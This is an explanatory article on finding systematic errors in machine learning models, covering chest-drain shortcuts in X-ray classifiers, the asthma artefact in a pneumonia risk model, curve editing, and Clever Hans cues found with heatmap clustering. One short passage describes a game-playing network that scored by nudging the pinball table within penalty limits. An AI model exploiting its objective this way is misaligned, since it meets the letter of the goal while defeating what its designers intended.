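# Debugging machine learning models with interpretable summaries of their systematic errors

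## What it means to debug a model with an interpretable summary

Debugging a machine learning model means finding and removing faults in what it has learned from its training data. These faults can rarely be traced to a line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training procedure set automatically. Developers mostly judge a model by its accuracy, the share of examples in a held-out test set that it gets right. Because accuracy is an average, a model with high accuracy can still fail repeatedly on one kind of input. Developers can look for such failures with an interpretable summary, a compact, human-readable account of how a model behaves over many inputs. It might be a set of curves, a few groups of errors with descriptions, or a list of named features inside the model. A person reads the summary, identifies a possible fault and checks whether it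 is real. Researchers have used this approach on medical risk models, image classifiers and, more recently, language models.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A well-documented fault of this kind occurs in detecting collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the radiologist labelled them by hand in the test set.

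The team reported the results as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Precision, the share of positive calls that were correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did badly on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

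Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the underlying problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subsets and performance differs between them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a medical model fails need not match the metadata its developers have, so hospital records often don't help identify those groups.

Newer models have the same fault. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Five scored better on images with drains. The sixth did not, but its AUC for collapsed lung on another dataset was only 0.45, so this is not very reassuring. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on the smallest quarter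 of collapsed lungs, which are hard to see. With a simple classifier on top of the frozen model, the best of the eight found 96.7% of these cases when a tube was present. Without a tube, all eight did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the best reported figure for cases without a tube to 72.0%.

### Error slices and the performance gap

A slice is a set of examples that share a property, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". A systematic error is one that a model makes repeatedly on inputs with a shared, describable property, and an error slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than on the whole. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure "worse" with the performance gap. For a model *f*, a dataset *D* and a group Φ within it,

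$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

which is the accuracy on all the data minus the accuracy on the group.

When a model does poorly on one group of images, its overall accuracy looks better the rarer that group is. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images. The model is right on 95% of 900 of them (855 correct) and on 50% of the other 100 (50 correct). Its overall accuracy is 905 out of 1,000, or 90.5%, which looks respectable, but its accuracy on the smaller group is 40.5 percentage points lower. If that group made up only 20 of the 1,000 images and both accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to 94.1% and the gap would grow to 44.1 points.

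Researchers choose how large a gap must be to count as a fault. Johnson and colleagues use a threshold of 20 points in their main analysis. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, use a threshold of 10 points, but they compare a slice with everything outside it instead. Under that comparison, the first invented gap would be 45 points.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also sort error slices by cause, drawing partly on the 2019 X-ray work. One cause is rarity. A group that makes up a tiny part of the training data adds little to the total error that training minimizes, so the model may never learn it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 81 of the 643 cases.

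Another cause is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The chest drain is such a cue, because doctors insert it after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so it can't help them make the diagnosis. A model that relies on drains is likely to miss collapsed lungs without them and to mistake healthy lungs with them for collapsed ones. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives some evidence of the second error. Among X-rays with no collapsed lung, the model's later layers gave more confidence to a collapse when a drain was present, although that confidence stayed below 0.25.

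The remaining cause is noisy labels, meaning wrong labels concentrated in one group. In a collection of limb X-rays marked "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist's review found that only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease had been labeled abnormal. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 for abnormalities in general. The disease is also visually subtle, so bad labels may not fully explain the lower AUC, and in practice the causes overlap.

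Data problems and spurious correlations need different repairs. If labels are wrong or groups are missing, a developer can relabel the images or collect more. The drain images, however, may all be correctly labeled and reflect real hospital practice, so collecting more of the same data would not remove the correlation.

### What a summary adds to a list of errors

The radiologist in the 2019 study happened to spot the pattern in a list of mistakes, but someone less familiar with chest X-rays might not have. A list of mistakes also leaves out the successes. For example, if half of the missed cases have no drain, that is alarming when only a fifth of all cases have none, but unremarkable when half do. A summary covers many inputs at once, and the useful kinds let a reader compare the model's mistakes with its successes.

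Summaries come in several forms:

- An additive model computes its prediction as a sum of separate contributions from the input variables, so a developer can draw each contribution as a curve and look for shapes that make no sense.
- A heatmap marks the parts of one image that contributed most to the output, and clustering thousands of heatmaps brings together images that the model classified on similar grounds.
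- A slice discovery method is an algorithm that groups data into candidate error slices with no advance list of the properties that matter, and some of these methods also attach a description in words.
- Concepts are human-named properties, such as "water background", that a model may represent internally or that developers can train it to predict on the way to its answer.
- A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many directions, called latents, which researchers often name after the inputs that activate them most strongly.

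Several of these depend on embeddings and clustering. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that gives an input's position in a space where similar inputs lie close together. Clustering groups inputs that are near each other in that space. In the common k-means method, the user picks a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centre points. It then assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

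Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on their network. They used the numbers that the network computes just before its final output as the embedding, ran k-means with two to five clusters, and looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. Drains were present in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of seeing the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where images showing surgical hardware, one of the known subgroups, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

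The drain may have been an easy case. As Eyuboglu and colleagues note, a model that relies on a cue probably carries information about it in its internal activity, where clustering can find it. Other causes of failure may not show up there. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance factors, such as differences in how a machine took the image, and those same factors can define an error slice.

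The lack of a visible pattern in a summary is also weak evidence that none exists, because a plot of an embedding can leave out information the embedding contains. Sourget and colleagues reduced their models' embeddings to two dimensions and saw no clear pattern by patient sex, but a small neural network trained on the full embeddings predicted sex with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.97.

### From summary to repair

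To debug a model with a summary, a developer summarises the model's behaviour, forms a hypothesis about where or why it fails, tests the hypothesis on new data or by an intervention, and repairs the model or its data. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes a similar cycle for image classifiers: identifying the bias, labelling and locating the artefact responsible, correcting the model, and evaluating it again. A later extension for medical models, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), starts from a few affected images and learns a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the artefact. It then uses that direction to find affected images that the first round of labelling missed.

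A hypothesis here is a statement in words, so whoever writes one has to decide what the group is. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a classifier that seemed to struggle with photos of car interiors and of race cars. A company building self-driving cars might not care about the interiors, but a sports broadcaster would care a lot about the race cars.

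The test needs new data because slice discovery algorithms look for errors, so they tend to return the failures within a group. Suppose a model recognises 90% of stop signs in snow, the same as in any other weather. An algorithm could still put the missed 10% into a slice of snowy stop signs, and a reader would conclude that snow was the problem. Johnson and colleagues describe how this mistake might lead a company to send cars out to collect snowy footage it doesn't need, and how retraining on that footage could even make the model worse elsewhere.

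New data can establish where a model fails without showing why. A model might do worse on collapsed lungs without drains because they are harder to see. Li and colleagues found evidence against this explanation by comparing small collapses with other small collapses. They also trained models to outline the collapsed region, and the best of these did slightly better on images without a drain (an overlap score of 0.308) than on images with one (0.248).

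An intervention is a more direct test. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an image-generating model to erase the collapsed lung from an X-ray while keeping the drain, and the classifier still predicted a collapse. The image generator had learned from the same kind of data and tended to remove the drain along with the disease, so the method takes one mask for the region to change and another for the region to protect. If the edit leaves traces of the collapse, the classifier's prediction may be correct.

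### Why the hypothesis must be refutable

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that debugging depends on claims that can be proved false. "The network's AUC is lower for collapsed lungs without drains" is such a claim, because it could have been proved false as soon as the radiologist finished labelling. It is hard to do the same for "The network looks at the wrong parts of the image." They say a falsifiable debugging claim needs a stable causal unit inside the model, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. Drawing on earlier work by Leavitt and Morcos, they argue that heatmaps often fall short because they help people build intuitions without committing anyone to a prediction.

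Their example is a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that drives the choice of the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron could respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could respond to men, in which case the model is working correctly. Both explanations fit the training data. Only sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors can distinguish between them, just as only X-rays showing the drain without the disease, or the disease without the drain, could reveal the classifier's reliance on the drain.

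In a position paper, Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability method on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None passes on all three. Models that predict named concepts pass on falsifiability, sparse autoencoders get a "maybe", and attention maps (a relative of heatmaps) fail on every criterion. These ratings are the authors' own judgement. A claim about a slice is easier to test than a claim about internal causes, because it concerns the model's outputs and anyone with suitable images can check it.

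### Four ways to validate the workflow

Checking one hypothesis is different from checking whether the whole procedure can be trusted. Researchers have four main ways of doing the latter.

Researchers can plant a fault in a model so that the right answer is known. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does this with the chest drain, using training data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs have one. Eyuboglu and colleagues did it in 1,235 test settings. Planting is the only one of the four that gives a proper count of misses, because nobody has a full list of the faults in a natural model. Its weakness is that experimenters plant the faults they can think of, in datasets where the relevant property is already labelled. The scoring can also be unfair, because a model trained to fail on one slice may fail on others by accident, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit.

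Fresh data show whether a hypothesis about a natural model is true, if someone can find enough examples that match the description, but they don't uncover faults that no one has thought to describe. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that debugging tools can therefore give a false sense of security, and they advise developers to keep running ordinary evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test sets.

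A summary can be accurate and still mislead the people who use it, and only a user study will show that. How useful the study is depends largely on what the researchers count as success. Earlier studies of slice discovery mostly tested whether people could find a description that fit the images, which doesn't guarantee that the model does badly on everything the description covers. Johnson and colleagues had participants write hypotheses and then checked them against other images. Even so, results from one display and one group of participants may not apply to others.

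Repair is the test closest to what a developer wants. If a fix aimed at the supposed cause closes the accuracy gap for the affected group without lowering accuracy elsewhere, the diagnosis was useful. It may still have been wrong, since extra training data can help a weak group for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A failed repair is also ambiguous, because the drain may be what misleads the classifier while the method chosen to remove the drain's influence may not work.

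## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers found a similar fault in a pneumonia model by reading its rules, whereas the radiologist in the chest-drain case worked from a list of mistakes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems learned if-then rules from past cases, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

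In the training data, asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, this was because they usually went straight to intensive care, which worked very well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home asthma patients, whose low death rate depended on that care. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for this explanation, and Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe it only as something researchers suspect.

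The most accurate models in the 1990s study were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have fixed, for example by retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they are.

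### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. It had 46 features per patient, including age, blood pressure, lab results and X-ray findings. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, which has the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *E[y]* is the predicted probability of death, *p*, and *g* converts it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve showing what one feature contributes at each of its values. Each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the extra contribution of a selected pair of features, and a developer can draw it as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer showed that cancer added the most risk for the youngest patients.

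Contributions to the log-odds add, so their effects on the odds multiply. If the asthma term contributes −0.3 (an invented number), it multiplies the odds of death by e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 0.74. Suppose a patient's risk would be 10% without the asthma term, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Multiplying by 0.74 gives odds of about 0.082, or a risk of about 7.6%.

The fitting procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees. A tree splits the range of a feature into a few intervals and gives each a constant value, so the finished curve is a series of steps. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones, a method called boosting. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the explainable boosting machine, a widely used version of this model, cycles through the features, adding one shallow tree for one feature at a time. After fitting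 the single-feature curves, the algorithm ranks the possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results and used the variation between them to draw error bars. They also shifted every curve so that its average contribution across the training patients was zero.

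To make a prediction, the model adds one value from each of the 46 curves and 10 grids to the constant, then converts the sum to a probability. There is no other step, so the curves, grids and constant are the whole model. A heatmap of a neural network, by contrast, comes from a separate calculation and can misrepresent the network.

A complete description of a model can still be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking only at those that matter most for one patient. *BAM* (2026) argues that even a single free-form curve can be hard to interpret, and restricts the curves to compact formulas.

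### Accuracy and other suspicious curves

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on both tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

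The readable model matched or slightly beat the less readable ones. The table leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues put those networks' lead over logistic regression on the pneumonia data at about 0.02, which would make them roughly as accurate as the additive model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports similar results for four kinds of model trained on data from a large stroke trial, all with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794. All these comparisons use tables of named features. The approach doesn't carry over directly to X-rays, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean very little.

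The 2015 model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s study had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients may also get earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before changing anything.

The age curve was harder to explain. Risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86, then dropped after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement, which could change a person's health insurance in the United States in the 1990s. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the fitting. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop after 100 was probably not real, because the dataset had very few patients that old and the error bars were wide. The curves let them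 ask these questions, but they would have needed more data to answer them.

### Faults from missing values

Some odd shapes in a model's curves come from how people recorded the data. In the pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate in the normal range. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that an explainable boosting machine trained on this data added 0.22 to the log-odds for rates between 38 and 125 and subtracted 0.04 for a rate of zero. If a hospital later started recording normal heart rates, the model would predict higher risk for patients with those healthy readings. Chen and colleagues fixed this by lowering the curve across the empty range to about its value at zero.

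Filling in missing values with the average causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues studied a model of deaths in intensive care that used the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Low values indicate poor lung function, and values near 1,000 are healthy. Predicted risk fell as the ratio rose, as expected, except for a sudden dip at about 323. Doctors often skip this test when a patient seems to be breathing well, so 60% of patients had no value. Whoever prepared the data had filled in the average of the other 40%, which was 323.6. The model had correctly learned that most patients at that value were healthy. But a patient whose measured ratio is 323 has impaired lungs, and the model would give that patient a low risk too.

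Editing the curve can't fix this, because healthy and sick patients share the same point on it and no single height is right for both. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate code, such as −1, and retraining the model. The dip barely lowers overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss it.

More sophisticated ways to fill in missing values may be worse. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements. Both gave many healthy patients ratios that were too low, which reduced the predicted risk for sick patients across ratios from 0 to 800 instead of at one value. They also built a detector that flags a feature when its curve bends unusually sharply at the average, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data. The detector checks only the average (or the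 median), so it would not catch an error spread over a wide range.

### Editing the curves

Caruana and colleagues write that a developer can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it doesn't shift the model's predictions up or down overall, because each term's curve averages zero. Other fields have adopted this kind of editing. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for a model that finds storm features in satellite images, and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses it for an engineering model of lateral spread. In both cases, the developers change curves to fit expert knowledge and don't retrain the model.

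Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills do this. A user selects part of a curve and can then flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or force it to rise or fall steadily. The tool shows how each change affects accuracy, both overall and for chosen groups of patients, and records edits so that users can undo them.

Wang and colleagues used the tool with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative edit because asthma patients may actually be at higher risk than average. They also raised the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them who had survived. The tool showed that the edit disproportionately affected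 women, who tend to live longer.

Another physician on the team edited a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, built from data on 26,564 patients. Its curve for body temperature had a small dip between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children for sepsis, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were. In several edits, the physician accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

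Accuracy on held-out patients can't show whether the asthma edit was right. The asthma patients in the test set got the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that treats asthma as protective should score better on them. A direct test would need asthma patients who had not received that care, and no hospital could ethically withhold it. The argument for the edit therefore relies on medical knowledge about what would happen without intensive care.

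Experts can also agree on what a curve means but disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, and five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third left it in, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that the editing tool would let people "just add whatever relationship they want".

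### Correlated features

Deleting a curve removes only that curve's contribution, and other curves may contain the same effect. Suppose nearly all asthma patients in the pneumonia data wheezed and few other patients did. One model might give asthma a contribution of −0.3 and wheezing none, while another gives each −0.15. The two models would make the same predictions for anyone with both conditions, and the data would include few patients with only one, so it would be hard to tell which model was right. Deleting the asthma curve from the second model would remove only half of the misleading reduction in risk score for patients with both.

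Removing asthma from the data and retraining could make the problem harder to notice, because the wheezing curve could take on most of the −0.3 and there would be no asthma curve in which to see it. Caruana and colleagues note more generally that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of the remaining correlated features. For the same reason, they caution against reading the curves as causes.

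*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* argues that training on features in rotation reduces the problem. Rotation prevents an entire effect from being attributed to whichever feature comes first. But it doesn't identify which of two closely related features the effect should be attributed to, and an effect split between several curves can look too small in each to worry about.

### Language models as readers

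Reading dozens of curves takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a text list of intervals and values, then asked GPT-4 about one curve at a time. In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 could read such lists. It gave the right value at a chosen point in 64 of 75 cases and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. GPT-4 also pointed out that predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. It suggested that the model might have had too few such patients to learn from, or that they might have received more intensive care. A clinician rated this answer as accurate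 and potentially useful.

When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the average risk for an 82-year-old, it found the right contribution, 0.29, but misinterpreted it by converting it directly into a 57.2% chance of death. This conversion leaves out the model's constant, though Lengerich and colleagues call the answer correct. If we start from the dataset's death rate of 10.86%, a contribution of 0.29 gives a risk of about 14%.

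Liu and Yang tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a harder setting. It couldn't see any curves and had to work out what each model did from its predictions for invented patients. Liu and Yang planted one fault in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and left 8 models unaltered. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on altered models. However, the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written specifically for those faults found all 24.

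GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, especially in explainable boosting machines, where it listed an average of 22.5 per run. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real steps that were too small to meet the threshold.

Liu and Yang then checked whether surprising patterns in the unaltered models were true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. Keeping only the relationships that also passed a statistical test on the training data raised the figure to 33%. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 passed the statistical test and held in the later patients, and an ordinary regression analysis had already found 16 of them.

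## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Developers often start debugging an image classifier from heatmaps of individual images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used heatmaps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). One classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. The team calls this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

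The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design that measures edge patterns in small patches of an image, summarises them as one long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. The other model was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The table gives their average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every photo containing the object above every photo without it.

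| Object | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 objects | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The Fisher vector model was 12 points behind on average but only about one point behind on horses. A developer comparing these scores would have investigated dogs and sheep rather than horses. Held-out testing couldn't expose the fault either, because the tag was about as common in the test photos as in the training photos.

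Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network didn't rely on the tag partly because it had already learned from ImageNet what horse-like animals look like. The Fisher vector model also keeps separate measurements for different areas of the image, so it can easily learn a cue that always appears in the same place. But neural networks can still learn to use the tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) shows two horse photos from the same benchmark. In one, the network's evidence for "horse" was on the tag, and in the other it was on the rider.

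### How layer-wise relevance propagation makes a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature attribution method, meaning one that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. LRP starts from the model's score for "horse" and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the units below according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels:

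$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance that unit *j* has received, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is how much the lower unit *i* contributed to activating unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and the three units below it contributed 2, 1 and 0, they receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. The total relevance stays the same at every step, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

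Sensitivity analysis, an older method, instead measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, while sensitivity analysis mostly highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's score most.

LRP's rule has several variants, and the choice of variant affects the heatmap. For the Fisher vector model, the last step spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps are much coarser than the network's. They still showed a strong response in the corner with the tag.

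### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

The team tested the hypothesis by editing photos. When they erased the tag from a horse photo, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's score barely changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The Fisher vector model classified this picture as a horse with the tag but not without it, so the meadow didn't cause the error.

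The edited photos are individual examples, so the team also compared each model's results on all the test horse photos that had a tag and all those that didn't. The Fisher vector model detected horses in a considerably larger share of the tagged photos than the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both groups.

Such a comparison can mislead when cues occur together. Both models seemed to do better on horses pictured with a show-jumping hurdle. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps marked the hurdle, but the network's marked the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Many of these photos showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, a view that the network recognised easily. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about the tag because it comes from heatmaps, not edited photos.

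### Clustering the heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a reader may not notice that the same odd patch keeps appearing. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps for a whole class of images:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same size, in this case a 20 × 20 grid, by adding up the relevance within each cell. The team got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
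3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to judge how many groups there are.
5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and look at examples from each.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* is a table of the links between heatmaps and *D* is a diagonal matrix of the total strength of each heatmap's links. *L* has one eigenvalue per heatmap, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups of heatmaps with no links between them.

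An invented example has four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. If a weak link of strength 0.1 is added between the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There is now only one connected group, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, shows that the group consists of two tight clusters. Real heatmaps rarely separate completely, so SpRAy looks for eigengaps as well as zeros. It then assigns heatmaps to clusters by running a method such as k-means on the eigenvectors that go with these eigenvalues. The team used a normalised version of *L*, which let them compare classes with different numbers of images.

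The clear gaps in the eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps came after the third and fourth. The team identified four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the tag in upright photos, and detecting the tag in wide photos.

The same analysis of the photos themselves produced only one group. The tag covers very few pixels, so it has little effect on the overall similarity between two photos, which depends mostly on scene and colour. In the heatmaps, however, the tag was often the strongest feature. Like the photos, the neural network's horse heatmaps formed a single group.

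The number of clusters can differ from the number of faults. The tag produced two clusters, probably because resizing portrait and landscape photos to the same grid put the tag in different places. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it is best suited to cues that stay in one place. If the tag had been in a different place in every photo, its heatmaps might not have formed a cluster.

### A cue that single heatmaps hid

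SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled out the shorter side by repeating the pixels at the edge. For a photo of a plane in flight, this usually added bands of plain blue. The network used these bands, which the researchers had not noticed when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object.

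The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps. One small cluster contained heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. A streak at the edge is easy to dismiss as noise in a single heatmap, but much harder to dismiss when a whole group of heatmaps has it.

To check, the team filled the bands with mirrored parts of the photo, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, and also tried cropping the photo to a square. Every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most. But most of the relevance in aeroplane photos was on the planes, so the bands seem to have been an extra cue that the network didn't need for most planes.

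A person still has to recognise what is odd about the clusters, and people often miss cues they don't know to look for. The person also has to decide whether an unexpected strategy is a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played Video Pinball and found that its heatmaps didn't highlight the flippers. The network scored points by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. That is a good way to win the video game, but a real pinball machine would probably end the turn.

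### ImageNet, repair and models trained without labels

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect by hand, so they scored how cleanly each class's heatmaps separated into groups and used the scores to decide which classes to inspect. The artefacts they found included watermarks and mannequin heads. The scores can only suggest which classes to inspect first, because a distinct group of heatmaps may come from a sensible strategy, such as detecting a horse and rider.

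They also proposed two kinds of repair. One adds the artefact to training images from other classes and retrains the model, so that the artefact no longer predicts any particular class. The other finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the artefact and removes the activity along that direction whenever the model runs. This avoids retraining, but it may also remove useful information along the same direction. The repairs reduced the models' reliance on artefacts, but results were mixed across the tests.

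In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues used techniques based on LRP and found that similar faults are widespread in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels. Developers often build several applications on one such model, so a fault in it can affect all of them.

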